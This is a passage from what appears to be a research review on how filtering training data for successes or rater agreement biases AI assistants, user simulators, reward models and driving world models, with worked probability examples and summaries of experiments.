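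The loss is worse for smaller groups. Suppose the disagreement comes from a minority who always prefer B, and the developer chooses three raters at random. If the minority is 30% of raters, B wins 7.3% of the retained items. If it is 10%, B wins about 0.14%, or one item in 730.

The filter also removes many of the questions on which the minority differs. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the questions and splits 70 to 30 on the other half. Filtering reduces the disputed questions from 50% of the data to 27%. The minority's preferences on those questions make up 15% of individual ratings before filtering and 2% of the labels after it.

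A unanimity filter raises measured agreement by removing dissenting annotators or labels. A looser version of this filter produced the rise in kappa that Wang and colleagues reported for HelpSteer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that high scores on the usual measures of agreement require such removal. That claim is too general, since clearer instructions can also raise agreement.

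The calculation assumes independent raters, but real raters often share a background. If the three raters on an item always agree, the filter removes nothing and A keeps its 70%. Unanimity within one group of raters can also hide a disagreement with another group. *Whose Gold?* looked at the 27.6% of MultiPref items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. The true rate of conflict is probably higher, because keeping only unanimous items selects the easier ones.

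### Filtered data describe a luckier environment

A success filter also changes what the retained data imply about the environment. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies methods that train a model to predict which actions people or programs took in runs that ended with a given payoff. A developer then specifies a high payoff and follows the predicted actions. Success conditioning is the simplest case, with success as the payoff.

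Their example is a choice between three actions. One of them always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The training data contain each action equally often. Now keep only the runs that paid exactly 1. Two thirds of these took the safe action, and one third took a gamble that pays 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. A model that imitates the retained runs will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average payoff is

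$$\tfrac13(-2.5)+\tfrac23(1)\approx-0.17,$$

although it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because the retained runs never include the gamble's losses. In these runs, the gamble always pays.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which imitating only the best runs can be worse than imitating all of them. One action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. A model trained only on the runs that received 100 learns to take the first action, which yields 1 on average. If the data contained both actions equally often, a model that imitated all the runs would average 5.5.

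Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about when this kind of imitation works. Call a goal *consistently achievable* if a model that imitates the runs which reached the goal will itself reach it every time. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, this holds if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\ \text{goal reached})$$

at every step, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. In other words, learning that a run reached its goal must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions.

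In the proof, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. Imitation copies the action probabilities from the successful runs. If the condition holds, the response probabilities in those runs are also the real ones, so new runs have the same distribution as the successful runs and all reach the goal. Conversely, if every new run reaches the goal, then selecting for the goal removes nothing and cannot change the response probabilities. An earlier version of the proof used only the most recent state and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the whole history.

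The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, replaces the payoff of each run with an average over similar runs:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. The training penalizes it if knowing a run's cluster makes the environment's next response easier to predict, so the clusters reflect what the agent did and leave out how lucky it was.
2. A second model estimates the average payoff in each cluster.
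3. The final model learns to predict actions from the current state and this average, and the developer asks it for a high average.

In the gambling example, each cluster could contain the runs that took the same action. Every run that gambled then gets a label of −2.5, even if the gamble paid off, and a model that aims for 1 always takes the safe action. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games at its best setting, compared with 57% for the method that used each run's own payoff.

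ESPER depends on a fairly good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable. Yang and colleagues add that it can merge two very different strategies if they have the same average payoff. A more basic problem is that the average in each cluster has to include the failures, so ESPER can't be applied to a dataset from which a success filter has removed them.

### In a conversation, the user's replies are the environment

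Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks that involve randomness, and they expect other agents to be the largest source of it in practice. They did not run experiments on conversations, so the rest of this argument is by analogy. An assistant chooses its own messages but not the replies, which play the same role as the outcome of the gamble.

Suppose an assistant handles returns in two ways, using each half of the time. The first is to ask for the order number. Customers give the right number 70% of the time, and the assistant then succeeds 90% of the time. The other 30% of the time they give a wrong number, and it succeeds only 20% of the time. Overall, this method works 69% of the time. The second is to look up the order by email address, which works 80% of the time.

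If the developer keeps only the successful conversations, 91% of the remaining customers who were asked for the number will have given the right one. A user simulator trained on these conversations will learn to give the right number 91% of the time. If the developer then uses the simulator to compare the two methods, asking for the number will succeed 84% of the time and looking up the email address 80%, even though asking works less well with real customers.

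*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) separates the assistant's contribution from the customer's by treating the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary player called "nature". It shows that the payoff of any run equals the average payoff plus the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of nature's moves (luck). In the example, the average success rate is 74.5%. In one successful conversation, the assistant asked for the number and got the right one. Asking lowered the chance of success by 5.5 points, to 69%. Getting the right number raised it by 21 points, to 90%, and whatever happened afterwards added the last 10 points. The conversation passes the success filter even though the assistant's choice made success less likely.

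A clearer question gets fewer wrong numbers in reply, and that improvement counts as skill in this scheme. Luck is only the variation in replies to the same message.

### Why imitating successes still improves the assistant

The same filter that misleads the simulator also improves the assistant slightly. The email address was used in 53.7% of the retained conversations, so an assistant that imitates them will use this better method slightly more often than before. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this kind of improvement follows from conditioning on success.

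Let $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the original assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$, where the state includes the whole conversation so far. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of eventual success after that action, and let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the assistant's actions. By Bayes' rule, the actions in successful runs have the probabilities

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} .$$

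This is the formula for the retained mix of users, with actions in place of groups. Compared with the unfiltered data, an assistant that learns $\pi_+$ exactly takes actions more often if their success rate is above average and less often if it is below.

The gain can be tiny. Russo gives the example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers, one of which pays off with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The original policy pulls each half of the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Among the successes, 50.5% came from the better lever. Imitating them raises the success rate to

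$$0.495^2+0.505^2=0.50005,$$

or 50.005%. Always pulling the better lever would give 50.5%, so success conditioning closes 1% of the gap.

The quantity that determines the gain is the *action-influence*, which measures how much the choice of action affects success:

$$I(s)=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^{2},$$

with both taken over the original policy's own choices. For the bandit it is $(0.005/0.5)^2=0.0001$. Russo proves that three things are equal in every state:

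$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_+}[Q(s,a)]-V(s)}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=I(s).$$

The first is the relative gain from choosing the next action with the new policy and then continuing with the old one. The second, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old. Using the new policy throughout therefore raises the chance of success from each state by at least the fraction $I(s)$. Since $I(s)$ is never negative, exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate. Developers can also use the identity as a simple check, because they can measure how far the policy has moved without testing it on anyone.

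Russo describes success conditioning as the exact solution to a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods look for the largest estimated improvement that keeps the new policy close to the old one, since the estimate becomes less reliable further away. Here, the measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence. The developer normally chooses how far the policy may move, but in this case the data determine the limit, which is the total action-influence along successful runs.

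This keeps the method's changes small, especially for rare actions. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 30% of confused customers. It asks a clarifying question in 1% of its conversations with them, and succeeds in 90% of those. After success conditioning, it will ask the question 3% of the time, and its success rate with these customers will rise to about 31%. Repeating the process would raise the rate further, and no round can lower it, but progress could stall if the assistant stopped trying alternatives.

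The guarantee covers only what the assistant does, not what happens to it. Successful runs contain both good actions and good luck, and the trained policy can imitate only the actions. Russo warns against confusing the situations that occur in successful runs with those the trained policy will meet. In the returns example, the trained assistant still gets a wrong order number 30% of the time when it asks for one, although wrong numbers make up only 9% of the replies in its training data.

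This also reconciles the theorem with the gambling example. If a run counts as a success when it pays exactly 1, the original policy succeeds half of the time, and the policy that imitates successes does so five times in six, as the identity predicts. The imitating policy still loses money on average because this definition of success ignores the size of the losses. Paster and colleagues ask whether the policy will reach the goal every time, as the retained runs did. It will not, but it will reach the goal more often than before, which is the question Russo asks.

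### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes exact learning. With unlimited data, the assistant would learn $\pi_+$ exactly even for confused customers, however small their share of the successes. In practice, only 90 of X's 720 successes involve confused customers, and the assistant has to learn from these how to serve 30% of the people it will meet. Russo's bound on the harm from imperfect learning is loose. Even in the most favorable case, an excess training loss of 0.02 allows the success rate to differ from the ideal by up to 10 points.

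In that favorable case, the environment has no randomness. An example is writing a single answer, where each word is added to the text so far. Luck then plays no part once the prompt is fixed. But prompts that usually lead to failure will still be rare in the retained data, by the same formula as for confused users. In a longer conversation, luck matters again because the customer's replies add randomness.

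The second assumption is that the filter's definition of success matches the true objective. When it doesn't, Russo shows that the gain from the next action, compared with the gain from a faithful definition, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}}\times\text{correlation},$$

where $\tilde I$ is the action-influence under the filter's definition, and the correlation measures whether the actions that pass the filter are also the ones that truly work. An imperfect definition can therefore do better than a faithful one if it separates good actions from bad more sharply. In a simulation with 100 levers, 99 had volatile payoffs averaging 0.5, and one reliably paid about 0.9. Counting only fairly high payoffs as successes picked out the reliable lever more quickly. Raising the threshold too far favored the volatile ones, and the trained policy became worse than the original.

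Customers who change their minds can make the correlation negative. Suppose a customer switches from a return to an exchange, and the filter checks whether the shop's records show a return. Half the time, the assistant switches to the exchange, which truly helps 90% of such customers but passes the check only 10% of the time. Otherwise it continues with the return, which helps 20% and passes 80% of the time. After success conditioning, the assistant continues with the return in 89% of cases. The share of customers it truly helps falls from 55% to 28%, while the measured success rate rises from 45% to 72%.

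### Which result applies to which use

Russo's theorem is the strongest argument for using a success filter when training an assistant. It explains why discarding failures can work so well, and the two assumptions are what to check when it doesn't. Experiments are needed to show whether real models, with limited data, come close to the ideal.

In the X and Y example, which concerns evaluation, the same gain is an error. If X generates the data and is then tested on the retained mix of customers, its score rises by a fraction equal to the squared ratio of the standard deviation of its success rates across customers to their mean. This is the formula for action-influence, with customers in place of actions. A gain from actions is real because the assistant can choose better actions next time. But it cannot choose its customers, so the 10.5 points that X gains on the filtered test would disappear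 in use. An evaluator can reweight the score if the true proportions of customers are known, and may be able to put bounds on it otherwise.

The results of Paster and colleagues matter most for models that simulate users, because these models have to reproduce users' replies, which a success filter distorts. These simulators also have no equivalent of Russo's guarantee. The unanimity calculation applies to reward models. Filtering for agreement can give better labels on questions of fact, but it makes a divided public look nearly unanimous on questions of taste.

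## Experiments that train on successful runs only

Russo's guarantee covers only models that learn perfectly from their successful runs. Experiments can show how much a success filter helps real models and what they lose when it removes the failures. Most of the relevant experiments concern code, mathematics, robots or cars. One trains an assistant on conversations, but language models wrote both sides of them.

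### Evidence for discarding failures

The largest benefit appears in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which built training data for coding agents from chains of related code changes in public software projects. The team had GLM-4.6, an open-weight language model, reproduce each chain one change at a time. GLM-4.6 also scored how well each attempt matched the human developers' change, from 0 to 1. If an attempt scored below 0.8, the agent could revise it up to three times using the judge's comments. The team discarded runs that never reached 0.8.

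To test the filter, the team trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 tasks with and without it:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with software tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
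| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The filter mostly kept training from making the model worse. It raised the average score by 0.216 compared with training without the filter, but the filtered model scored only 0.016 higher than the model before any training. All of that gain came from SciCode. The average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.485.

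The fall to 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs is surprisingly large, because a model that perfectly imitated its own runs would perform as it did before. The fall must therefore involve imperfect learning as well as bad examples. Perhaps training on a small number of long runs weakens a model's earlier abilities, and failed runs do more harm than successful ones. The comparison also has only one score per condition, with no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs.

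Success filters gave smaller and less consistent gains on conversations. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (2024), Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues had a larger language model play a client and a smaller one play an agent, such as a shopkeeper, doctor or genie. The agent had to follow a workflow of four, six or seven questions. The researchers generated about 9,000 dialogues, trained the agent on different selections of them, then ran 100 new dialogues with each trained agent.

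| Dialogues used for training | Share kept | Workflow steps completed afterwards | Dialogues that reached an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | – | 2.15 | 26% |
| All | 100% | 2.22 | 29% |
| Random selection | 10% | 2.15 | 24% |
| Reached an ending | 26% | 2.22 | 26% |
| Completed at least five steps | 8% | 2.41 | 32% |
| Completed at least six steps | 2% | 2.11 | 22% |
| Top 5% by share of workflow completed | 5% | 2.54 | 36% |
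| Top 1% by share of workflow completed | 1% | 2.31 | 29% |

Keeping only the dialogues that reached an ending was no better than keeping everything. The best filters selected dialogues by their progress through the workflow, but they stopped helping when too strict, probably because too little data remained. The top 1% is only about 90 dialogues. With 100 test dialogues per agent, the standard error on each percentage is nearly 5 points, so the difference between 29% and 36% could easily be due to chance.

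Nine people also rated 20 dialogues from each of five agents. They preferred the agent trained on the top 5% in all but one category. But they rated the agent trained on dialogues with at least five completed steps no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, on success, adherence to the workflow and overall quality. One possible reason is that the five-step filter removed every dialogue on the shorter workflows, such as those with four questions, however well the dialogue went.

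### World models that have never seen a crash

A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path for the car, and generates a video of what would happen. A self-driving car could use one to compare plans before acting. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that standard driving datasets contain almost no crashes. Crashes are rare, and the people who record the data usually brake or steer in time. Almost every dangerous situation in these datasets therefore ends safely, as it would if someone had filtered them for success, although nobody did.

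The team trained a new world model on ordinary driving and on 6,194 clips of real crashes. They compared it with two published models, Vista and GEM, on 100 crashes outside the training set. Each model received one image and the path the camera car took, but no information about how other road users would move. People then judged whether each video contained a collision, without knowing which model had made it.

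When the starting image came from half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in 9% of scenes, GEM in 12%, and the new model in 86%. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, Vista and GEM either moved the camera car off the path they were given or kept the gap between the vehicles from closing, so no crash occurred. In one scene, Vista made a crossing van disappear.

A model trained on crashes might generate them during normal driving too, so the team also tested uneventful clips. On 50 from the same collection as the crash videos, the new model generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips from an ordinary driving dataset, no model exceeded 1%. The 8% represents four clips, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 19%. Crash clips made up 41% of the new model's training examples, far above their frequency on any road, so there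 is no reason to expect it to generate collisions at realistic rates, although the team calls it "neutral".

The new model also led to better choices of action. The team took 200 simulated scenes in which two driving programs proposed different paths, only one of them good. Each world model generated the outcome of both paths, and the same scoring rule picked the better outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the new model, and perfect choices would have averaged 0.959. Since the bad paths all scored below 0.2, the new model must have led to the right choice about four times in five, and Vista about three times in five.

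In a further test, the team pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a slow-moving van with a human driver, and checked which action each model would have led to at 60 moments across six trials. Before the dummy started to cross, the right choice was to keep going. Vista led to that choice every time and the new model did so 90% of the time, with braking slightly early as its only error. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model always led to braking, while Vista did so only 30% of the time.

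The study does not isolate the effect of the crash videos. Vista and GEM differ from the new model in other ways, and the new model's training put extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. A version of the same model trained without crashes would have been a better comparison. The crash test also used the same video collection as the training, but the simulated scenes and the dummy test did not.

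Even so, Vista and GEM make the kind of errors that Paster and colleagues predict for a model of the environment.

### Learning from parts of failed runs

Discarding a whole failed run also discards the steps that were not mistakes. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 failed runs of a coding agent and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. They then tried to keep the other steps. They sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from a public collection in which 61% of runs had failed. Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as a critic, labeled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful.

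During training, the harmful steps stay in the text that the model reads, but the model does not learn to produce them. It can therefore practice responding to a mistake without practicing the mistake. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, and tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training runs | Average share of tasks solved | Tasks solved at least once in seven tries |
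|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| 5,000 failed | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Both, all steps | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, skipping harmful steps in failed runs | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, skipping harmful steps in all runs | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Adding failed runs to the training data, but skipping their harmful steps, scored 1.3 points higher than training on successes alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). This gain is small given that it required twice as many runs and $660 in fees for the critic. The share of tasks solved at least once did not change, which suggests that the model became more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve but did not learn to solve new ones.

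The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had labeled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. So most of the mistakes in the failed runs probably remained in the training data. The false alarms may explain why also applying the critic to successful runs lowered the score to 29.4%.

Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, used failures in a different way, on mathematics problems. A model attempted each problem 16 times. The usual method trains on a correct solution and discards the wrong ones. Deng and colleagues instead joined several attempts into one training example, with wrong solutions first, a short prompt to reflect after each, and a correct solution at the end. They included more wrong attempts for problems on which the model failed often and in varied ways. If $r$ is the share of attempts that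 failed and $u$ is the number of different wrong answers, the number included is

$$k=\min\bigl(k_{\max},\ \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u\rfloor\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ and $k_{\max}$ are constants.

Both conditions used the same problems and the same correct solutions. With 15,000 training examples, LLaMA3-8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 27.9% to 34.0%. With 100,000 examples, it rose from 38.8% to 41.3%. Another model, DeepSeekMath-7B, gained 3 and 2 points.

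The variety of wrong attempts mattered as well as their number. With the same number of wrong attempts per example, using different wrong answers gave 43.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 40.7% for repeating the most common wrong answer. The joined examples are longer than single solutions, so some of the improvement over the usual method may come from the extra training text. The method also still filters for success, because Deng and colleagues excluded any problem that the model never solved in its 16 attempts, as they had no correct solution to put at the end.

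### Robots, failed demonstrations and poor successes

Adding failed demonstrations without labeling them as failures also does little to improve robots' success rates. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) collected 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of a person steering a simulated robot arm to lift a cube. A standard imitation method succeeded 71.0% of the time when trained on the successes alone and 71.6% when trained on both successes and failures.

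Their own method trains the model on demonstrations labeled as successes or failures. It gives each demonstration a small set of adjustable numbers that influence what the model attends to, and training makes the attention patterns for successes and failures more different. When the robot runs, it finds the successful demonstration whose starting image is most like the current image and uses that demonstration's numbers. This raised the success rate to 77.8%, but the same method reached 74.2% without failed demonstrations, so the failures account for only about half of the gain.

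Adding the ten failures whose attention patterns were closest to those of successes gave a success rate of 79.4%, compared with 77.8% for adding all 50 failures and 71.8% for adding the ten furthest away. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that the model learns from near misses which small differences decide the outcome. The ranking of 79.4% over 77.8% is not reliable, because success rates varied by several points between training runs and the study covers a single simulated task.

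As described earlier, Chen and colleagues discard failed demonstrations and also successful ones that resemble the robot's own failures. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, this raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. On four tasks with a real robot, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 trials per condition. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the success rate rose from 0% to 20%.

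These gains are much larger than those from using failed demonstrations, but the tests suited the method. Chen and colleagues deliberately mixed strategies of different reliability, including some from scripted programs, and the filter removed 16% to 67% of the demonstrations for the peg task. Adding the robot's own successful runs to the original demonstrations reached only 88.2%, because the unreliable strategies remained in the data.

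The filter itself depends on failures, so a developer who had deleted the robot's failed runs could not build it.

### Do models lose the ability to recover?

A success filter leaves some recoveries from mistakes in the training data, which matters because a model trained only on runs without mistakes might not learn how to recover from them. In Slinko and colleagues' data, the critic marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs as harmful. Even allowing for false alarms, some of these must be mistakes from which the agent recovered. The filter removes difficult recoveries more often than easy ones, because difficult ones are more likely to end in failure.

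In *CCDP*, Razmjoo, Calinon and colleagues (2025) trained a standard robot imitation method on successful demonstrations, then tested it on tasks where the first attempt often fails, such as opening a door without knowing whether it slides, lifts or pulls. The robot tended to repeat actions that had already failed. When packing objects into baskets, it kept trying to use full ones.

They then built a recovery method from the same successes. Where the demonstrations contain different actions for similar situations, the method treats each action as an alternative if another fails. A separate part of the model learns to steer away from failed actions towards these alternatives. Success rates were well above the standard method's, with more than 90% on the packing task. So successful demonstrations can be enough to teach recovery if they are varied.

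In a task where the robot had to move an object of unknown weight, it should have tried the gentlest suitable action first. The recovery method followed this order 66% of the time, compared with 88% for the standard method. The recovery method also needs something to detect failures, and it assumes that an action that failed once will fail again.

The evidence from conversations is thinner. Ulmer and colleagues found that when a client's reply was far from the sample answers in the workflow, their agents usually improvised and failed to return to the workflow. This may reflect the limits of a small model more than the effects of filtering. The results of Shim and colleagues are more relevant, since models trained only on cooperative customers improved less with difficult ones. But that experiment directly changed which customers were in the data, which a success filter does only indirectly.

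A direct test would be to train the same model with and without failed runs and count how often each version recovers from a mistake. The gains from marking failures in code and mathematics are consistent with the idea that models learn from those failures how to recover, but a higher final score could have other causes.

### Why the results differ

The table compares results for models that choose actions. The "marked" column covers methods that label wrong runs or steps for the model, or that skip the wrong steps in training.

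| Study and measure | Successes only | Failures added, unmarked | Failures added, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Agency*, average of five benchmarks | 42.1% | 20.5% | – |
| Slinko and colleagues, coding tasks solved | 30.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| Miyamoto and colleagues, cubes lifted | 71.0% | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| Deng and colleagues, mathematics, LLaMA3-8B with 15,000 examples | 27.9% | – | 34.0% |

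The effect of training on unmarked failures ranges from disastrous to harmless, and much of the difference may depend on which model produced the runs. GLM-4.6 learned from its own failures, which contained little that it could not already do. Qwen2.5-Coder learned from a far stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could learn how to search a codebase, edit files and run tests even from failed runs, and training on failures alone raised its score from 7.0% to 27.7%. The same kind of data can hurt a stronger model. In a separate comparison in *daVinci-Agency*, training GLM-4.6 on 66,000 examples from the same source as Qwen's lowered its SWE-bench score from 0.608 to 0.404.

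Marking failures matters because plain imitation treats every recorded step as a good example. Methods that mark failures use them differently. Slinko and colleagues never train the model to write a harmful step, while Deng and colleagues train it to write out the wrong solutions, followed by a prompt to reconsider. Both methods did better than training on successes alone. The model apparently needs some sign that a step was wrong, but the sign can take several forms.

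The amount of data left also limits how strict a filter can be. Ulmer and colleagues got their best result with about 450 dialogues and lost most of the gain with about 90. Chen and colleagues could discard up to two thirds of their demonstrations because the rest still covered the task. They warn that their filter reduces the range of situations in a robot's training data, and recommend it only for the last stage of training.

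The driving study belongs in a separate category because a world model has to predict bad outcomes as well as good ones.

### How far the results carry over to conversations with people

In coding and mathematics, the problem stays the same however the model approaches it. Discarding failed runs removes mistakes and reduces the share of hard problems. In conversation, it also changes which users the assistant learns from. The benefits of filtering in code may therefore carry over to the assistant's own choices in conversation, but coding experiments cannot measure the harm from losing confused users.

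The one customer-service benchmark in the *daVinci-Agency* comparison gives a slight reason for caution. Training on filtered coding runs lowered the score on retail tasks from 0.675 to 0.632. A later training set of only 239 longer runs raised it to 0.707 but lowered the score on airline tasks from 0.620 to 0.597. GLM-4.6 played the customers, so these results provide little evidence about real people.

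Robots and conversational assistants both act in surroundings they do not control, but customers can change their minds. Applied to conversations, the recovery method of Razmjoo and colleagues would stop offering an exchange after a customer refused one, even though she might want it five minutes later. Training on near misses may carry over better. The most useful failed conversations could be those in which the assistant handled a confused customer almost correctly, though nobody in these studies tried this.

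The driving result probably applies most directly to user simulators, which, like Vista, predict how others will react. A simulator trained without examples of customers giving up would make a frustrating assistant look acceptable, much as Vista made it look safe to keep driving towards the dummy. The size of the effect may differ, however. A collision is easy to recognize, while a customer who closes the window may be satisfied or fed up. The driving team could also use an existing collection of crash videos, but someone who downloads a filtered set of conversations has no such source of failed ones.

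Step-level filtering would be fairly easy to adapt to customer conversations. In the coding runs, the model reads the software's replies but does not learn to write them. A customer's messages could be treated the same way. An assistant could then learn from a good reply to the woman returning the lamp, such as asking her to check the order number, even though she left before the end. Deciding which replies were good would be harder. A capable critic missed 72% of the harmful steps in code, where there is a correct fix, and a conversation with someone who is still making up her mind may not have one.

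## Experiments that remove disagreement and inconsistent raters

A test can show that a coding agent failed at a task, but ratings have no such check. If someone scores an answer 20 today and 80 tomorrow, or if two people prefer different answers, the data alone do not show whether anyone made a mistake. An agreement filter discards these ratings either way. This does little harm if the ratings are noise, but if they record what people want, no later step can restore that information.

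### How often people contradict themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used to train AI do not reflect a preference. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

The team looked for inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts by how harmful it would be to answer them. The team used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

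Both rates include some reasonable differences in scoring. In PRISM, the team matched pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the rest, the answers differed, so giving them different scores was not a contradiction. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and it rises to 55% in a larger pool of about 44,000. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that made the same request in different words, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

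Some raters contradict themselves in ways that are hard to explain. In 44 cases in PRISM, the same person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

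Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real opinion that had not settled.

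This sorting relies on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar messages as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them. There may be other explanations, such as a score that depended on what the person had just seen from another chatbot. But a reward model could probably learn little of use from the three scores for "Hi there!".

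### What happens when the less consistent raters are removed

To see how inconsistency affects the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each rater in PluriHarms. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme with at least five rated prompts, the team calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the same number of their scores, drawn at random}} .$$

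A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes.

The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half of that gap, though the paper describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes. The team also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

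Ghafouri and colleagues favor excluding answers that reflect no preference, or giving them less weight. They interpret these results to mean that unstable scores pull the average towards leniency, and that removing them brings the labels closer to what people think. They do not want to remove every inconsistent answer, since some reflect real but unsettled views.

On the other reading, the filter selects people with stricter views. The inconsistency ratio uses the variance of a person's scores across different prompts on a theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt, so it can penalize careful distinctions. Suppose one privacy prompt asks how to look up a public record and another asks how to track a former partner's phone. Someone who scores them 10 and 95 has high variance within the theme, while someone who scores both 80 has none. The second person counts as more consistent but may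 only be judging by topic.

It is unclear from the data which reading is right, because there is no independent measure of how harmful the prompts are. In a simulation that drew five raters for each prompt, 17 majority verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts would probably change with any half of the raters, and the paper has no comparison with a random half.

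Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 raters, so removing inconsistent raters would probably not remove a particular demographic group. It would still disproportionately remove lenient views, because more lenient raters tended to be less consistent. Any cutoff would also be somewhat arbitrary, because the raters did not divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one.

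Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether it would be better.

### Evidence that cleaning helps

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They applied each to four datasets, trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model using pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

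The most reliable method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models preferred the answer that the original label had rejected. The table gives the average score that a seventh reward model assigned to the trained assistants' answers, and the number of cleaning methods that did better than no cleaning.

| Training data | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels reversed | Methods better than no cleaning |
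|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 of 13 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 of 13 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 of 13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 of 13 |

Removing the disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, but cleaning the data lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

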